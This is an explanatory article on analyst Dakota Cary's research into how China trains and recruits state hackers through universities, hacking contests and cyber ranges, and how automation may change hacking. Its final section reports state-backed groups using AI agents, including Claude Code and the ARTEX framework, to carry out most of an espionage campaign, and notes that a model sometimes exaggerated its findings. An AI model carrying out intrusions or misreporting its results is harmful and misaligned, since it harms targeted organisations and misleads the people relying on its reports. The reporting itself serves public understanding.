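# Dakota Cary on China's training of state hackers and the automation of hacking

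## Who Dakota Cary is and what he argues

Dakota Cary is an American analyst who studies where China's hackers train, which agencies employ them, and where those agencies get their tools. He works mostly from public Chinese-language documents. Since 2021 he has published a series of reports, testified to a commission that advises the US Congress, and written many shorter commentaries. Most of this work bears on whether China is training and equipping state hackers faster than the United States can respond.

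Cary began this work as a research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's page on him, *Dakota Cary*, lists his early reports on university research, automated hacking contests and the training of cybersecurity students. He then advised clients on Chinese hacking teams at a consultancy, Krebs Stamos Group, according to *Dakota Cary*, his author page on the news site CyberScoop. By 2024 he had moved to SentinelOne, which sells security software and publishes research on hacking groups. SentinelOne's *Cybersecurity 2026* (2025), a collection of staff forecasts, gives his title as Senior Security Advisory Consultant. His research there includes *Malicious Apprentice*, on the schooling of two men tied to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that broke into more than 80 telecommunications companies. He is also a nonresident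 fellow at the Global China Hub of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, whose *Dakota Cary* page lists both the fellowship and his job at SentinelOne.

### Basic concepts

Security researchers seldom know at first who is behind a break-in, so they group intrusions by shared tools, servers and targets, and give each group a label. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a group that pursues its targets over a long time, usually with a state behind it. American security companies named two such Chinese groups APT1 and APT3. Because each label refers to a pattern of activity, the people behind it may turn out to be soldiers, intelligence officers or hired contractors.

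The two arms of the Chinese state that matter most in Cary's work are the Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The MSS is China's main civilian intelligence service and runs hacking operations both directly and through contractors. Its 13th Bureau, publicly called the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, appears often in his reports. The bureau helps protect government networks and also oversees some of the ministry's hacking, so a contest or laboratory that carries its name could serve either purpose. The PLA, China's armed forces, has its own hacking units, universities and laboratories. From 2015 its hackers belonged to a branch called the Strategic Support Force, which appears repeatedly in the reports Cary wrote at CSET.

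The policy of military-civil fusion connects these services with civilian institutions. *The China Defence Universities Tracker*, a project of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes it as using the civilian sector to maximise military power. A university laboratory or a private company can thus end up working for the armed forces or the intelligence service. In CSET's *Academics, AI, and APTs* (2021), Cary stressed that the policy aims to shorten the time between a civilian researcher's discovery and a government operator's use of it.

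The discovery is often a vulnerability, a flaw in software that can let an attacker in. An attacker who finds one writes an exploit, code that uses the flaw, while a defender writes a patch to fix it. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Cary (2021) groups discovery, patching and exploitation as the "vulnerability lifecycle". Because either side can use the same discovery, it matters a great deal who learns of it first. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Once the maker knows, the flaw becomes an n-day, but attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the patch.

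Hackers practise these skills in capture-the-flag contests (CTFs). Cary and Benincasa (2024) describe two main types in *Capture the (red) flag*. In a Jeopardy contest, teams solve separate puzzles, each hiding a piece of data called the flag. In an attack-defence contest, every team receives the same computer system and must break into its rivals' copies while guarding its own. Both run on a cyber range, a simulated network where people can attack and defend without breaking the law. Cary (2022) writes in *Downrange* that attackers can also rehearse on a range that copies a real target, such as an electrical substation.

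Much of this serves a political goal set in 2014, when Xi Jinping, China's leader, pledged to make the country a "cyber powerhouse". Cary calls the phrase intentionally vague, and ministries turned it into specific policies over the following years. From 2015 they standardised university degrees in cybersecurity. In 2017 they began to certify the best programmes as World-Class Cybersecurity Schools, and in 2018 they issued rules to promote hacking contests. They also began building a National Cybersecurity Center on a site of 40 square kilometres in Wuhan, the subject of Cary's *China's National Cybersecurity Center*. According to CSET's summary of that report, the campus is meant to supply talent and technology that the hacking teams of the MSS, the police ministry and the PLA lack. Cary likes to quote Xi's remark that "competition in cyberspace is, ultimately, a competition for talent",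 and closed his testimony to Congress's commission by agreeing with it.

### The argument

Drawn together from these writings, Cary's case has four premises and a conclusion.

1. China trains and tests large numbers of skilled hackers.
2. Its security services recruit from the institutions that train them, and work with those institutions.
3. Automation will raise the scale and pace of hacking, and China is preparing people to use it.
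4. Chinese law and a market of private contractors bring vulnerabilities and stolen data to the state in ways that the United States does not match.

Cary concludes that China's capability is likely to grow relative to America's unless the United States improves its own training and research.

Cary has not published the argument in this form. Its order, numbering and single conclusion are reconstructed from texts he wrote for different readers over several years. He comes closest to stating the whole argument in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Cary 2022), where he said that China's cyber capabilities were "poised to blossom" over the next decade as universities turned out more graduates and research advanced. The first two premises stay close to his words there. He described university ties to state hackers as a spectrum, from ordinary teaching to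 help with military operations, and thought that most schools were probably near the teaching end.

The third premise goes further beyond what Cary wrote. In *Robot Hacking Games* he wrote that automated tools promise to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities, which is one part of hacking, but that complete tools did not yet exist. A few months earlier he had judged that artificial intelligence "almost certainly will not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace", though he allowed on the same page that machine learning might transform how hackers run their operations. The part about preparing people comes from *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* (Cary, 2021), which compares what Chinese and American cybersecurity students learn about artificial intelligence.

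Two of Cary's publications bear on the fourth premise. *Sleight of hand*, which he wrote with Kristin Del Rosso, examines a 2021 Chinese rule that requires anyone who finds a software flaw to report it to a ministry within 48 hours. The Atlantic Council's summary of the report contrasts this rule with the voluntary system in the United States. In his contribution to SentinelOne's forecasts, Cary expects contracted hackers to read China's Five-Year Plan documents to learn which technologies Chinese customers will pay to have stolen.

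Cary explicitly stated the conclusion's conditional only about university courses. In *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline*, he wrote that the difference in teaching "may grant China a growing advantage", but that China's lead was short and its programme haphazard, and that prompt American action would leave it without a significant edge. Elsewhere he says that the United States "may need to invest more" in automated tools, and in the testimony he urges better computer science teaching in high schools and easier immigration for Chinese experts and their families. Extending these statements to a forecast about national capability as a whole is an inference, and the "likely" in the reconstructed conclusion is firmer than his usual "may". In 2022 he placed China at "near-peer status", and he does not hold that it has overtaken the United States.

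Some of the premises also depend on others. A country could train many hackers and lose nearly all of them to banks and software firms, so the first premise matters for state power only if the second holds. The fourth depends partly on the first, because the reporting rule yields more when there are more skilled researchers to find flaws. Automation could make China's investment in people more valuable if it multiplies what a trained person can do, or much less valuable if it replaces that person. The conclusion compares China with the United States, so it also depends on American capability, which Cary examines far less closely than Chinese institutions.

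The publications that carry most of the argument are these:

| Date | Publication | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | *Academics, AI, and APTs* | CSET |
| July 2021 | *China's CyberAI Talent Pipeline* | CSET |
| July 2021 | *China's National Cybersecurity Center* | CSET |
| September 2021 | *Robot Hacking Games* | CSET |
| February 2022 | Testimony on China's cyber capabilities | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
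| September 2022 | *Downrange* | CSET |
| September 2023 | *Sleight of hand*, with Kristin Del Rosso | Atlantic Council |
| October 2024 | *Capture the (red) flag*, with Eugenio Benincasa | Atlantic Council |
| 2025 | *Malicious Apprentice* | SentinelOne |

### How he works, and what his sources can show

Cary reads course lists, contest notices, laboratory web pages, government plans, American indictments and company records, looking for links among schools, firms and security services.

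His study of university courses is typical of his work. He compared the 11 Chinese universities that then held the World-Class certificate with 20 American universities designated Centers of Academic Excellence in cyber operations, the nearest US equivalent. He checked whether each university's cybersecurity degree included at least one class on artificial intelligence or machine learning. He could not open the course catalogues of two Chinese universities, one of them the PLA's Information Engineering University. He could not open Wuhan University's either, but he pieced together an answer from professors' web pages. The sorting is rough in places. For example, the main table lists no such class at Shandong University, but the appendix lists one on machine learning. More important, a university gets a "yes" whether it offers a single optional class or a demanding sequence of them, and Cary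 concedes that the quality of the teaching is hard to judge.

Counting people is harder still. For *Capture the (red) flag*, Cary and Benincasa gathered contest records from three listing websites and added to them from blogs and social media accounts. They assumed four people per team where a source gave only the number of teams, and filled in missing years with the average of the other years. They warn that the totals run high because the data don't distinguish returning contestants from new ones. If a team of ten competes two years in a row and replaces two members in between, the data show twenty contestants instead of twelve. Even the number of contests depends on which ones are left out. *Capture the (red) flag* counts 129 distinct competitions since 2004, while *A Walking Red Flag (With Yellow Stars)* (Cary, 2024), the summary of a conference talk, gives more than 150 since 2017.

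Evidence about ties between particular organisations is generally firmer. For the testimony, Cary used old web pages from the Harbin Institute of Technology recording where its graduates went to work, and a US indictment that described recruitment at Hainan University. An indictment names people and acts, but it remains an allegation until tested in court. He also relied on a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua, that the Strategic Support Force had signed a training agreement with six universities and three defence companies. The agreement is not public, and Cary says its details are therefore unclear. In the Salt Typhoon case, he combined two kinds of record. ITPro's *Researchers claim Salt Typhoon masterminds learned their trade at Cisco Network Academy* reports that the two men co-own a company named in a US government advisory and had been top students in a 2012 contest run by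 the network equipment maker Cisco.

Government plans are good evidence of what officials want but poor evidence of what anyone has achieved, and the state media that report on the results have a strong incentive to praise them. In *Downrange*, Cary acknowledges that he found it hard to get technical details of a large cyber range in Guiyang and knew one official standard for industrial ranges only from summaries. He sometimes treats secrecy as evidence. He and Benincasa suspect that one student contest used a real intelligence target, largely because of the confidentiality promises entrants had to sign, but they state that they have "no conclusive proof".

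A web page that lists the PLA as a laboratory's partner is close to proof that the partnership exists, but course lists and contest notices cannot show how well the laboratory's graduates perform against a defended network. Classified work is inaccessible in both countries. When Cary compares Chinese and American spending on automated tools, he allows for the possibility of secret American programmes. His comparison therefore covers only the public parts of the two efforts, and one country may disclose much more of its work than the other.

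The supply of documents is also shrinking. In May 2023 Cary spoke to Bloomberg about Beijing's efforts to limit foreign firms' access to Chinese data sources. He later said that the Party released only a vague outline of its long-term science plan in 2021 and marked the full text for "internal circulation only", because an earlier plan had drawn too much American attention. If fewer contests or military laboratories appear in public records from now on, China could be doing less or only publishing less.

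## How universities, contests and cyber ranges supply state hackers

The most direct evidence that China's security services draw on its universities concerns six schools. Cary first studied them in *Academics, AI, and APTs*. In 2022 he described them again to Congress's commission, arranging them by how closely each works with state hackers.

### Six universities

Cary put Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology among the less directly involved universities. They mainly teach students whom the state later hires. The security company FireEye had named both as recruiting grounds in its 2013 report on APT1. Zhejiang's students can take classes on writing intelligence reports and on attacking and defending AI systems. Many of Harbin's cybersecurity graduates from 2008 to 2014 joined the PLA's 54th Research Institute, and in 2020 the US Justice Department indicted four members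 of that institute for hacking the credit bureau Equifax. Cary did not trace any of the four back to Harbin, so his evidence does not show that its graduates took part in the hack.

Xidian University is the clearest of the six cases because the MSS itself does part of the teaching. The university runs a graduate degree jointly with the Guangdong office of the MSS's 13th Bureau, the office that managed the contractors behind APT3. Xidian admits the students and awards the degrees, while the bureau provides practical training and assigns its own employees as mentors. The two also work together on research projects that meet the bureau's "actual needs".

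The arrangement at Hainan University was less formal. Cary writes that US prosecutors charged a Ministry of State Security officer and a professor at the university with espionage. As early as 2013, the professor allegedly recruited students at campus hacking contests and offered students and colleagues bounties for software flaws. One of his shell companies listed the university library as its address. Cary and Benincasa also cite a *Financial Times* investigation that found the ministry's Hainan bureau had hired students to translate stolen documents.

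In 2015 a professor at Southeast University hosted a hacking contest, and technical traces connected him and the contest to an attempted break-in at a US defence contractor. Cary concluded that students had earned points by attacking the contractor's real network. He thought it would be equally troubling if the students had not practised on a live target and the professor had instead used his university equipment to help with an operation, alongside a security company called Beijing TopSec. Cary considered the contest less important than Purple Mountain Laboratory, which the university ran with the PLA's Strategic Support Force.

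Shanghai Jiao Tong University teaches its cybersecurity degree on a PLA base, and reporting by *The New York Times* and Reuters between 2010 and 2014 tied some of its computers and email addresses to military hacking campaigns. Those technical traces have since faded, but Cary judged that the university "almost certainly still supports operations". He based this partly on a research institute there that lists "APT attack testing and defense" among its work, which he called a bold admission. The phrase would also fit a laboratory that imitates APT attacks to test defences, so the evidence for current support is weaker than the evidence for the earlier period.

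These cases cannot show how common such ties are. CSET presents the six as universities with relationships to APT teams, and a study that starts from known ties will find ties at every school it examines. The six are less than 1 percent of the 792 Chinese universities that offer cybersecurity degrees, a count from a 2025 report by an industry ministry centre and its partners, according to Huanqiu's *全球网络安全人才缺口达480万 高校应如何培养?* (2025). Cary told the commission that the full distribution was unclear and that most schools probably only teach. He also described China's recruiting methods, such as career fairs and alumni events, as typical for governments.

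The Strategic Support Force's 2017 training agreement suggests more organised recruitment. According to the Xinhua report that Cary quoted, the six universities would recommend candidates for priority recruitment, and the partners would hold contests and the force would hire the best entrants. Harbin and Shanghai Jiao Tong both signed. But the PLA abolished the force in April 2024, as the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) reports, and the 2017 terms may not have survived the reorganisation.

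### Certified schools and the Wuhan campus

More schools have government certification than have these direct ties. Cary reported that by mid-2021 the education ministry and the internet regulator had named 11 World-Class Cybersecurity Schools. The founding rules, translated in CSET's *Notice on the Publication of Management Methods for the Demonstration Project* (2017), let cybersecurity undergraduates enter these schools without the usual graduate entrance exam and arranged government and private funding. According to a CyberScoop article, however, the designation apparently brings prestige but no extra money. It also helps banks and intelligence services alike judge graduates quickly.

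Some certified schools emphasize hands-on training. Sichuan University, one of the first seven certified, says its training moves from the classroom to a cyber range and then to live networks. The certified schools also support the Qiang Wang Cup, a national contest co-hosted by the PLA Information Engineering University, so the military regularly sees their best students compete.

The National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan is the largest state investment in training that Cary has described. Construction began in 2017. The plan covers seven centres for research, teaching and new businesses, along with two laboratories and a National Cybersecurity School. The school alone had received more than 2.6 billion yuan by the time CSET published its *National Cybersecurity Center Map*. Wuhan University and Huazhong University of Science and Technology teach on the campus, and the MSS's 13th Bureau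 has an office in one of the laboratories.

According to CSET's *China's National Cybersecurity Center*, the school's first class of 1,300 was due to graduate in 2022, and officials hoped to reach 2,500 graduates a year. A separate training centre could teach 6,000 people a month, mostly working professionals early or midway in their careers. CSET estimated that the two could train more than 500,000 people in a decade. At full capacity, the training centre's students would outnumber the degree graduates by almost 30 to 1, so most of the total would be people taking courses and certificates. Those who finish the courses may get preferential treatment from nearly 30 companies, which suggests that many will go to private employers.

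CSET published these figures before the first class had finished, so they cover plans and capacities but not how many of the 1,300 graduated or who hired them. In March 2026 the education ministry approved China's first stand-alone cybersecurity university, also in Wuhan, to train staff for government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and large state companies, according to Global Times' *China’s first university focused on cybersecurity to start enrollment in autumn 2026* (2026). It opened in a district with more than 400 cybersecurity companies, according to *网络空间安全学院迎来开学报到日 校长一对一迎新* (2026). Its first intake, in August, was 100 students, according to *网安学院新生“两手空空”轻装报到 刷脸即可完成认证* (2026). That is far fewer than the thousands planned for the older campus, though first intakes are usually small.

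### Hacking contests

Contests give students practice that lectures cannot, and they let observers identify skilled participants. Of the 129 competitions that Cary and Benincasa identified, 54 recur every year: 51 capture-the-flag contests, two contests for exploiting unknown flaws, and one that combines both. They excluded events that a university held only for its own students, contests for product ideas, and contests held abroad with no Chinese organisation involved. They counted only final rounds to avoid duplication, and found between 37 and 56 competitions a year from 2017 to 2023.

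Most of the recurring contests attract between a few hundred and two thousand people a year. The ten largest each attract about 5,000 or more, and the biggest is the Wangding Cup, run under the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. The attendance figures are rough. Cary and Benincasa put the cup's largest observed attendance at more than 35,000 in one part of their study and more than 50,000 in another. They also count returning contestants again each year, so the figures are a better measure of how much practice takes place than of how many hackers China has.

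State sponsorship is easier to establish. In 2018, the internet regulator and the police ministry issued a notice encouraging other ministries to promote contests and restating that hackers needed police approval to compete abroad. Sponsors now include the education and industry ministries, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the police, the MSS and the PLA. Cary and Benincasa compare the contests to four overlapping national college sports leagues, each with its own government patron. They also credit China's hackers with some of the growth in contests, which sped up after Chinese teams did well in Las Vegas and Vancouver in 2013 and 2014.

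The evidence for recruitment varies from contest to contest. The police ministry uses the Wangding Cup to pick candidates for a talent programme. The MSS's 13th Bureau and the education ministry founded the Information Security Ironman Triathlon, which drew more than 300 universities in 2024. Its first edition sent 90 students to a three-month closed training camp, and a committee then recommended them to member companies of a trade association. Semi-finalists now enter a National Cybersecurity Talent Database, but Cary and Benincasa found so few traces of it that they think it may never have got going. They found no formal recruitment through the Qiang Wang Cup, but thought the military was unlikely to pass up the chance to recruit there.

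Cary and Benincasa suspect that students in one contest, the Zhujian Cup, attacked a real foreign system. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence work, first held the contest over New Year's Eve 2023 for 200 students from 29 universities. Entrants completed a political background check and promised to delete any data they took and any backdoors they left on the target. Such a clean-up would be unnecessary on an ordinary cyber range, and the organisers named no range supplier. This circumstantial case is reasonable, but it concerns one event among dozens, and Cary and Benincasa chose which contests to describe partly for the contests' apparent security ties.

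### Cyber ranges

Cary surveyed the cyber ranges where this practice happens. CSET withdrew the first edition of the survey and directed readers to an updated one, in which Cary found that 19 of China's 34 provinces had built ranges or were building them. He then examined five ranges with demonstrable ties to the military or security services, leaving out the PLA Information Engineering University's own range and general-purpose commercial ones.

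| Range | Tie to the military or security services |
|---|---|
| National Big Data Cyber Range, Guiyang | The state defence-industry agency praised its work on military-civil fusion |
| Guangcheng City, Chengdu | PLA teams joined its annual contest, according to an executive at a range supplier |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Research partners include the PLA's National University of Defense Technology |
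| Zhejiang Lab | The same PLA university has a representative on an oversight committee |
| Space range of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation | The owner supplies the PLA with satellites and missiles |

Partnership and ownership are real ties, but they do not show what anyone practised on the ranges. Cary wrote that the PLA "may" use Peng Cheng to rehearse attacks. He inferred this from its partners and from the involvement of a Shanghai Jiao Tong professor who runs a PLA-affiliated laboratory. In the one contest he describes on the space range, the teams came from utilities and private companies, not the PLA.

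Much of the activity is also defensive. Several cities built ranges that imitate their own traffic systems, cameras and power supply so that staff could learn to protect them. Other ranges test cars and household devices for flaws. Cary listed better protection of China's own infrastructure and data as the first effect he expected from the ranges, and more effective attacks as the second. A person who learns to defend a power network also learns a good deal about attacking one, but the training alone does not show whether that person will work in defense or attack.

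Leaked files from the company CyberPeace partly answer this objection. NetAskari's *Critical strike* first reported the files, which came from a developer's infected computer. According to Recorded Future News' *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors’ critical infrastructure*, the files describe a platform that copies the real networks of China's "main operational opponents" around the South China Sea and Indochina. A reconnaissance group maps the copied power or transport network and an attack group uses the map to break in, but no group has the role of defending it. The platform records every step so that analysts can replay the operation and compare teams.

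Outside experts judged the files authentic with high confidence. Allar Vallaots, who helps run the Estonian range used for a NATO exercise, concluded from how strictly the platform's networks were separated that its users were "rehearsing here more than training". The files do not name the customer, but the experts saw no plausible alternative to a government. Cary told Recorded Future News, "We don't see the purchase order, but we see what they built." The files are much stronger evidence of offensive use than anything in his 2022 survey.

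CyberPeace is also one of the two main companies that supply ranges for China's recurring contests. The other, Integrity Tech, ran the ranges for at least 26 of them, including the Wangding and Qiang Wang cups. In September 2024 the FBI announced that it had seized a network of hijacked devices that Integrity Tech operated in connection with the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon. US agencies had counted more than 260,000 affected devices in June of that year.

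Between late 2024 and early 2025 the US government indicted or sanctioned three Chinese security companies: i-SOON, Sichuan Silence and Integrity Tech. Danowski and Benincasa, in *Simulation Meets Reality*, found that all three had sold cyber range services, which train people through live attack-and-defence exercises. Some companies accused of supporting state hacking therefore also train the wider workforce, though the finding does not show how many of the people they trained went on to work for the state. Danowski and Benincasa identified 120 companies in this business, and the US accusations against three of them are not evidence about the other 117.

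### Skill and shortage

An appendix to Cary's testimony contains one of the few measures in his work of results, rather than inputs such as degrees, contests and ranges. It lists what a large American platform paid people who reported software flaws in 2021. Researchers in China earned about $4.2 million, or 10 percent of the total, second only to researchers in the United States, who earned 15 percent. Cary took this as evidence that China's talent rivals that of the leading countries. The data cover one platform for one year and do not show where the researchers trained. But companies pay for flaws that work, so the payments are better evidence of skill than attendance at a contest.

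Chinese officials describe a workforce that is too small and lacks practical experience. A government study translated in CSET's *Research Report on the Status of China’s Information Security Professionals* (2019) found too few practitioners, many of them burdened with ordinary computer maintenance. CSET's 2021 study of the Wuhan campus put the shortage at 1.4 million people. In CSET's *2022 White Paper on the Live-Fire Capabilities of Cybersecurity Talents* (2022), an education ministry committee forecast a gap of 3.27 million by 2027 and said universities were training only about 30,000 people a year. It also reported a serious shortage of people with practical attack and defence experience.

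Later official reports give no clear update for China. The shortage of 4.8 million in the 2025 industry report is a worldwide figure, according to Huanqiu. The same report found that 91.3 percent of the institutions had built training rooms, while only 52.4 percent had enough practical projects. Tan (2026), in *《网络安全人才实战能力报告—AI赋能篇》发布*, summarises for Xinhua a report released in September 2026 under the guidance of education ministry and State Council advisers. According to that report, AI security staff tend to have little experience, too few people do the work full-time, and many organisations leave it to their ordinary security or development teams. Tan gives no total for the shortage. Integrity Tech, one of the report's three lead editors, sells training and so gains from talk of a shortage, which is a reason for some caution about the size of these estimates.

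The shortage weakens Cary's case less than one might expect from the totals. Most of the missing workers would guard hospitals, factories and local governments. An intelligence service needs far fewer people, but it has to compete for the best of them. CSET argued in 2021 that the deficit made it harder for the military to recruit qualified people. Cary testified that the security services sometimes made large technology companies process data for them, and suggested that the services might lack the staff to do it themselves. The contests and campuses are partly a remedy for this problem, so their number is also a sign of how serious officials think it is.

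### Two hackers from outside the elite schools

Cary's study of the Salt Typhoon campaign suggests that China's state hackers do not all come through elite programs. In *Malicious Apprentice*, published by SentinelOne, he matched Qiu Daibing and Yu Yang, two owners of a company linked to the campaign, to students of the same names who represented Southwest Petroleum University in the 2012 contest of Cisco's training academy. Qiu's team won first prize in Sichuan province and third place nationally, and Yu's came second in the province. The academy's courses covered some of the Cisco products that Salt Typhoon later exploited.

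The identification depends heavily on Qiu's name. Cary estimated from two databases that about 3,194 people in China share it, but the percentages he prints multiply to about 32, so the match may be stronger than he claimed. Yu Yang is a common name and adds little by itself. But the two names also appear together on patents, the companies are in the right province or line of work, and a LinkedIn profile places a Qiu Daibing at the same university. Cary's conclusion that they were "almost certainly" the same men is reasonable, though owning a company does not prove who carried out the hacking.

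China's cybersecurity reforms did not favour Southwest Petroleum. An education ministry centre gave its computer science degree a C-minus, the lowest rating, and its software engineering degree a C. Part of the two men's training came from an American company whose academy has taught more than 200,000 people in China, nearly all of whom, Cary stresses, never attack anyone. The two men competed three years before the state began to standardise cybersecurity degrees, so their careers cannot be used to judge whether the reforms work, but they do show that China could produce capable state-linked hackers without the certified schools or the Wuhan campus. Counting elite graduates will therefore miss some of these hackers. Cary similarly advised employers to test what applicants can do, because a degree may be only a modest guide to their ability.

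## What AI may automate, and whether skilled people still matter

Cary's first report on AI and hacking, *Academics, AI, and APTs* (CSET, 2021), examined research at the six universities with ties to Chinese hacking groups. He found that all six employed people who applied machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to cybersecurity. Most of their papers concerned defence, such as spotting malicious software or unusual network activity. The papers on attack mostly dealt with finding and exploiting software flaws.

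The Record's *Chinese universities connected to known APTs are conducting AI/ML cybersecurity research* summarises the work at each school. The Southeast University professor who hosted the suspicious hacking contest was studying how to detect abnormal network traffic. At Shanghai Jiao Tong, most researchers worked on defence, but some used machine learning to find software flaws or guess passwords more accurately. Two professors at Xidian who claimed an affiliation with the security services concluded that machine learning was best suited to finding vulnerabilities. One of them had submitted 20 flaws to China's national database. Zhejiang's researchers studied how to attack AI systems, for example by corrupting the data a model learns from.

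At the Harbin Institute of Technology, 49 of the 51 papers on AI were about medicine. Cary suspected that the university was doing security research without publishing it, because it had clearance for top-secret projects and its laboratories' descriptions mentioned security research. The descriptions support his suspicion, but the small number of security papers adds little, since a university that did little security research would also publish few papers about it.

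### Two statements about AI

Cary's two statements about AI in this report seem to conflict. He was almost certain that AI would not fundamentally alter competition in cyberspace, but thought machine learning "may prove to be transformative" for traditional cyber operations.

The two statements can both be true if "competition" means the long contest between states and "operation" means one attempt to break into a network. If China and the United States both adopted a tool that finds flaws ten times faster, their hackers would work very differently, but neither country would gain an advantage over the other, and they would still be competing to find flaws first. Cary was also much more confident about the first statement than the second.

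This reading doesn't fit everything Cary wrote. Cary also called machine learning potentially "game-changing" in the competition between nations, and wrote that even a momentary operational advantage can bring a government lasting gains. If one country adopted the technology well before the other, transformed operations could alter the competition. The first statement therefore seems to depend on both countries adopting AI at a similar pace, or on any lead being too short to matter much.

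### Machines that find software flaws

Programmers already use software to look for flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program large numbers of strange inputs until one makes it crash. Another technique, symbolic execution, treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would lead the program to a particular point in its code.

In August 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas to test whether machines could find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help. Seven systems competed. They earned points for patching their own software without slowing it down and for proving that they could exploit their rivals' copies. Cary notes that the software was simpler than most programs in wide use. The winning system, Mayhem, came from a Carnegie Mellon University team called ForAllSecure. It then competed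 against 14 human teams and finished last, though it led two of them for a while.

Chinese officials had followed the challenge since DARPA announced it in 2014. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, compared Mayhem's brief lead to the program AlphaGo's victory over a champion Go player earlier in 2016. Cary called the comparison "a bit hyperbolic". Xu then urged China to develop automated systems for attack and defence. China held its first Robot Hacking Game in Wuhan in 2017 and copied the American event down to the coloured lights on the server racks. Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, and the PLA's National University of Defense Technology won. A source told Cary that one Chinese team had copied code published by a contestant in the American challenge.

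The MSS's 13th Bureau and the education ministry oversaw the first three of these contests. In 2019 the PLA Information Engineering University and the internet regulator oversaw one at the Qiang Wang Cup, and in 2021 a laboratory under the PLA's weapons-development department ran another, the Zongheng Cup. Cary took these two contests as a sign of growing military interest. He thought the MSS might have moved its research in-house, so its absence from later contests did not mean it had given up on the technology. Integrity Tech, which US authorities later linked to Flax Typhoon, hosted all the contests.

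The Zongheng Cup also introduced teams of two people and an automated system. This format suited the technology of the time, since Cary found that nobody had yet built a complete tool for discovering, patching and exploiting flaws. Companies used some of the parts, mainly to search for flaws, but they did not trust software to install patches by itself, and most exploits still needed manual work. Operators who knew the systems well could also diagnose errors more easily. Some people in the industry were more enthusiastic. The chief executive of Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company with close state ties, called automated vulnerability discovery an "Assassin's Mace", a weapon that gives a weaker power an edge over a stronger one.

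The contests are limited evidence about AI because, as Cary explains in an endnote, neither the American nor the Chinese systems used machine learning. They followed reasoning procedures their programmers had written in advance. The Robot Hacking Games show that China wanted automated hacking tools and brought together people who could build them, but the language models behind the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 work quite differently.

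### Recounting the AI courses

In his course comparison, the main evidence that China is preparing people to use AI in hacking, Cary reported that 8 of 11 World-Class Cybersecurity Schools included a class on AI or machine learning in their cybersecurity degrees, compared with 1 of 20 American programmes certified in cyber operations. The appendix to Cary's comparison shows how much the eight differ:

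| University | AI teaching described in the appendix | Cary's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Xidian | Optional undergraduate classes on machine learning and on AI and big data | Yes |
| Wuhan | Two classes on AI and security, inferred from professors' web pages | Yes |
| Beihang | One class on AI and its security applications, for doctoral students | Yes |
| University of Science and Technology of China | AI and security as separate classes | Yes |
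| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | Research topics involving AI, with no class named | Yes |
| Sichuan | At least one class on AI or machine learning | Yes |
| Southeast | One optional research class on AI | Yes |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | One class on AI | Yes |
| Shandong | One class on machine learning | No |
| PLA Information Engineering | Catalogue inaccessible | Unknown |
| Huazhong | Catalogue inaccessible | Unknown |

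Counting Shandong's class raises the Chinese total to nine. Leaving out Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, where Cary lists research topics instead of classes, brings it back to eight. The two inaccessible catalogues could raise it to ten. But only Wuhan and Beihang had classes that clearly combined AI with security, and Beihang offered its class only to doctoral students.

The American total may be too low. The University of Science and Technology of China received a "yes" because its students could take AI and security separately. Twelve of the 20 American programmes are part of computer science degrees, and computer science departments commonly teach machine learning. Carnegie Mellon, which received a "no", has a machine learning department. Cary does not say whether students in these programmes could take machine learning classes as electives. If they could, applying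 the same rule to both countries would narrow the gap considerably.

A smaller difference remains after the recount. Most of China's certified schools offered some AI teaching to cybersecurity students by 2021, while the American certificate did not require any. This is too little to show that Chinese graduates were better at using AI to attack or defend networks. The comparison is also dated, because machine learning classes in those years usually taught students to build and train models. The hackers of 2026 mostly used models that AI companies had already trained, and a person can learn to direct one of these without taking such a class.

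### AI-assisted intrusions in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an espionage campaign. Anthropic had high confidence in its attribution to the Chinese state. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions. The model sometimes exaggerated its findings, so the hackers had to check them.

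By September 2026 Google was reporting that some hacking groups had begun to build systems that carry out large parts of an intrusion with less human involvement, according to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026). A much larger campaign followed in October. That summer a Chinese engineer had released ARTEX, a set of AI agents meant to help organisations test their defences, and hackers adapted it for attacks. ARTEX relies on outside models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

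The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese state-backed group, which it calls Vapor Panda, started using ARTEX on 17 October. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike told Kapko (*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, 2026) that about 70 percent of the targets, or roughly 140, had been compromised. That figure includes both confirmed break-ins and cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside the networks of only nine organisations. The number of serious breaches probably lies between nine and 140.

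The change in speed is easier to see. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Kapko that hackers working by hand had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. An agent may try many things that fail, so the number of commands doesn't measure success. But the pace helps investigators recognise an automated attack. In 2021 Staffan Truvé, Recorded Future's chief technology officer, told The Record that AI-driven attacks would be impossible to detect except through inhuman speed or volume.

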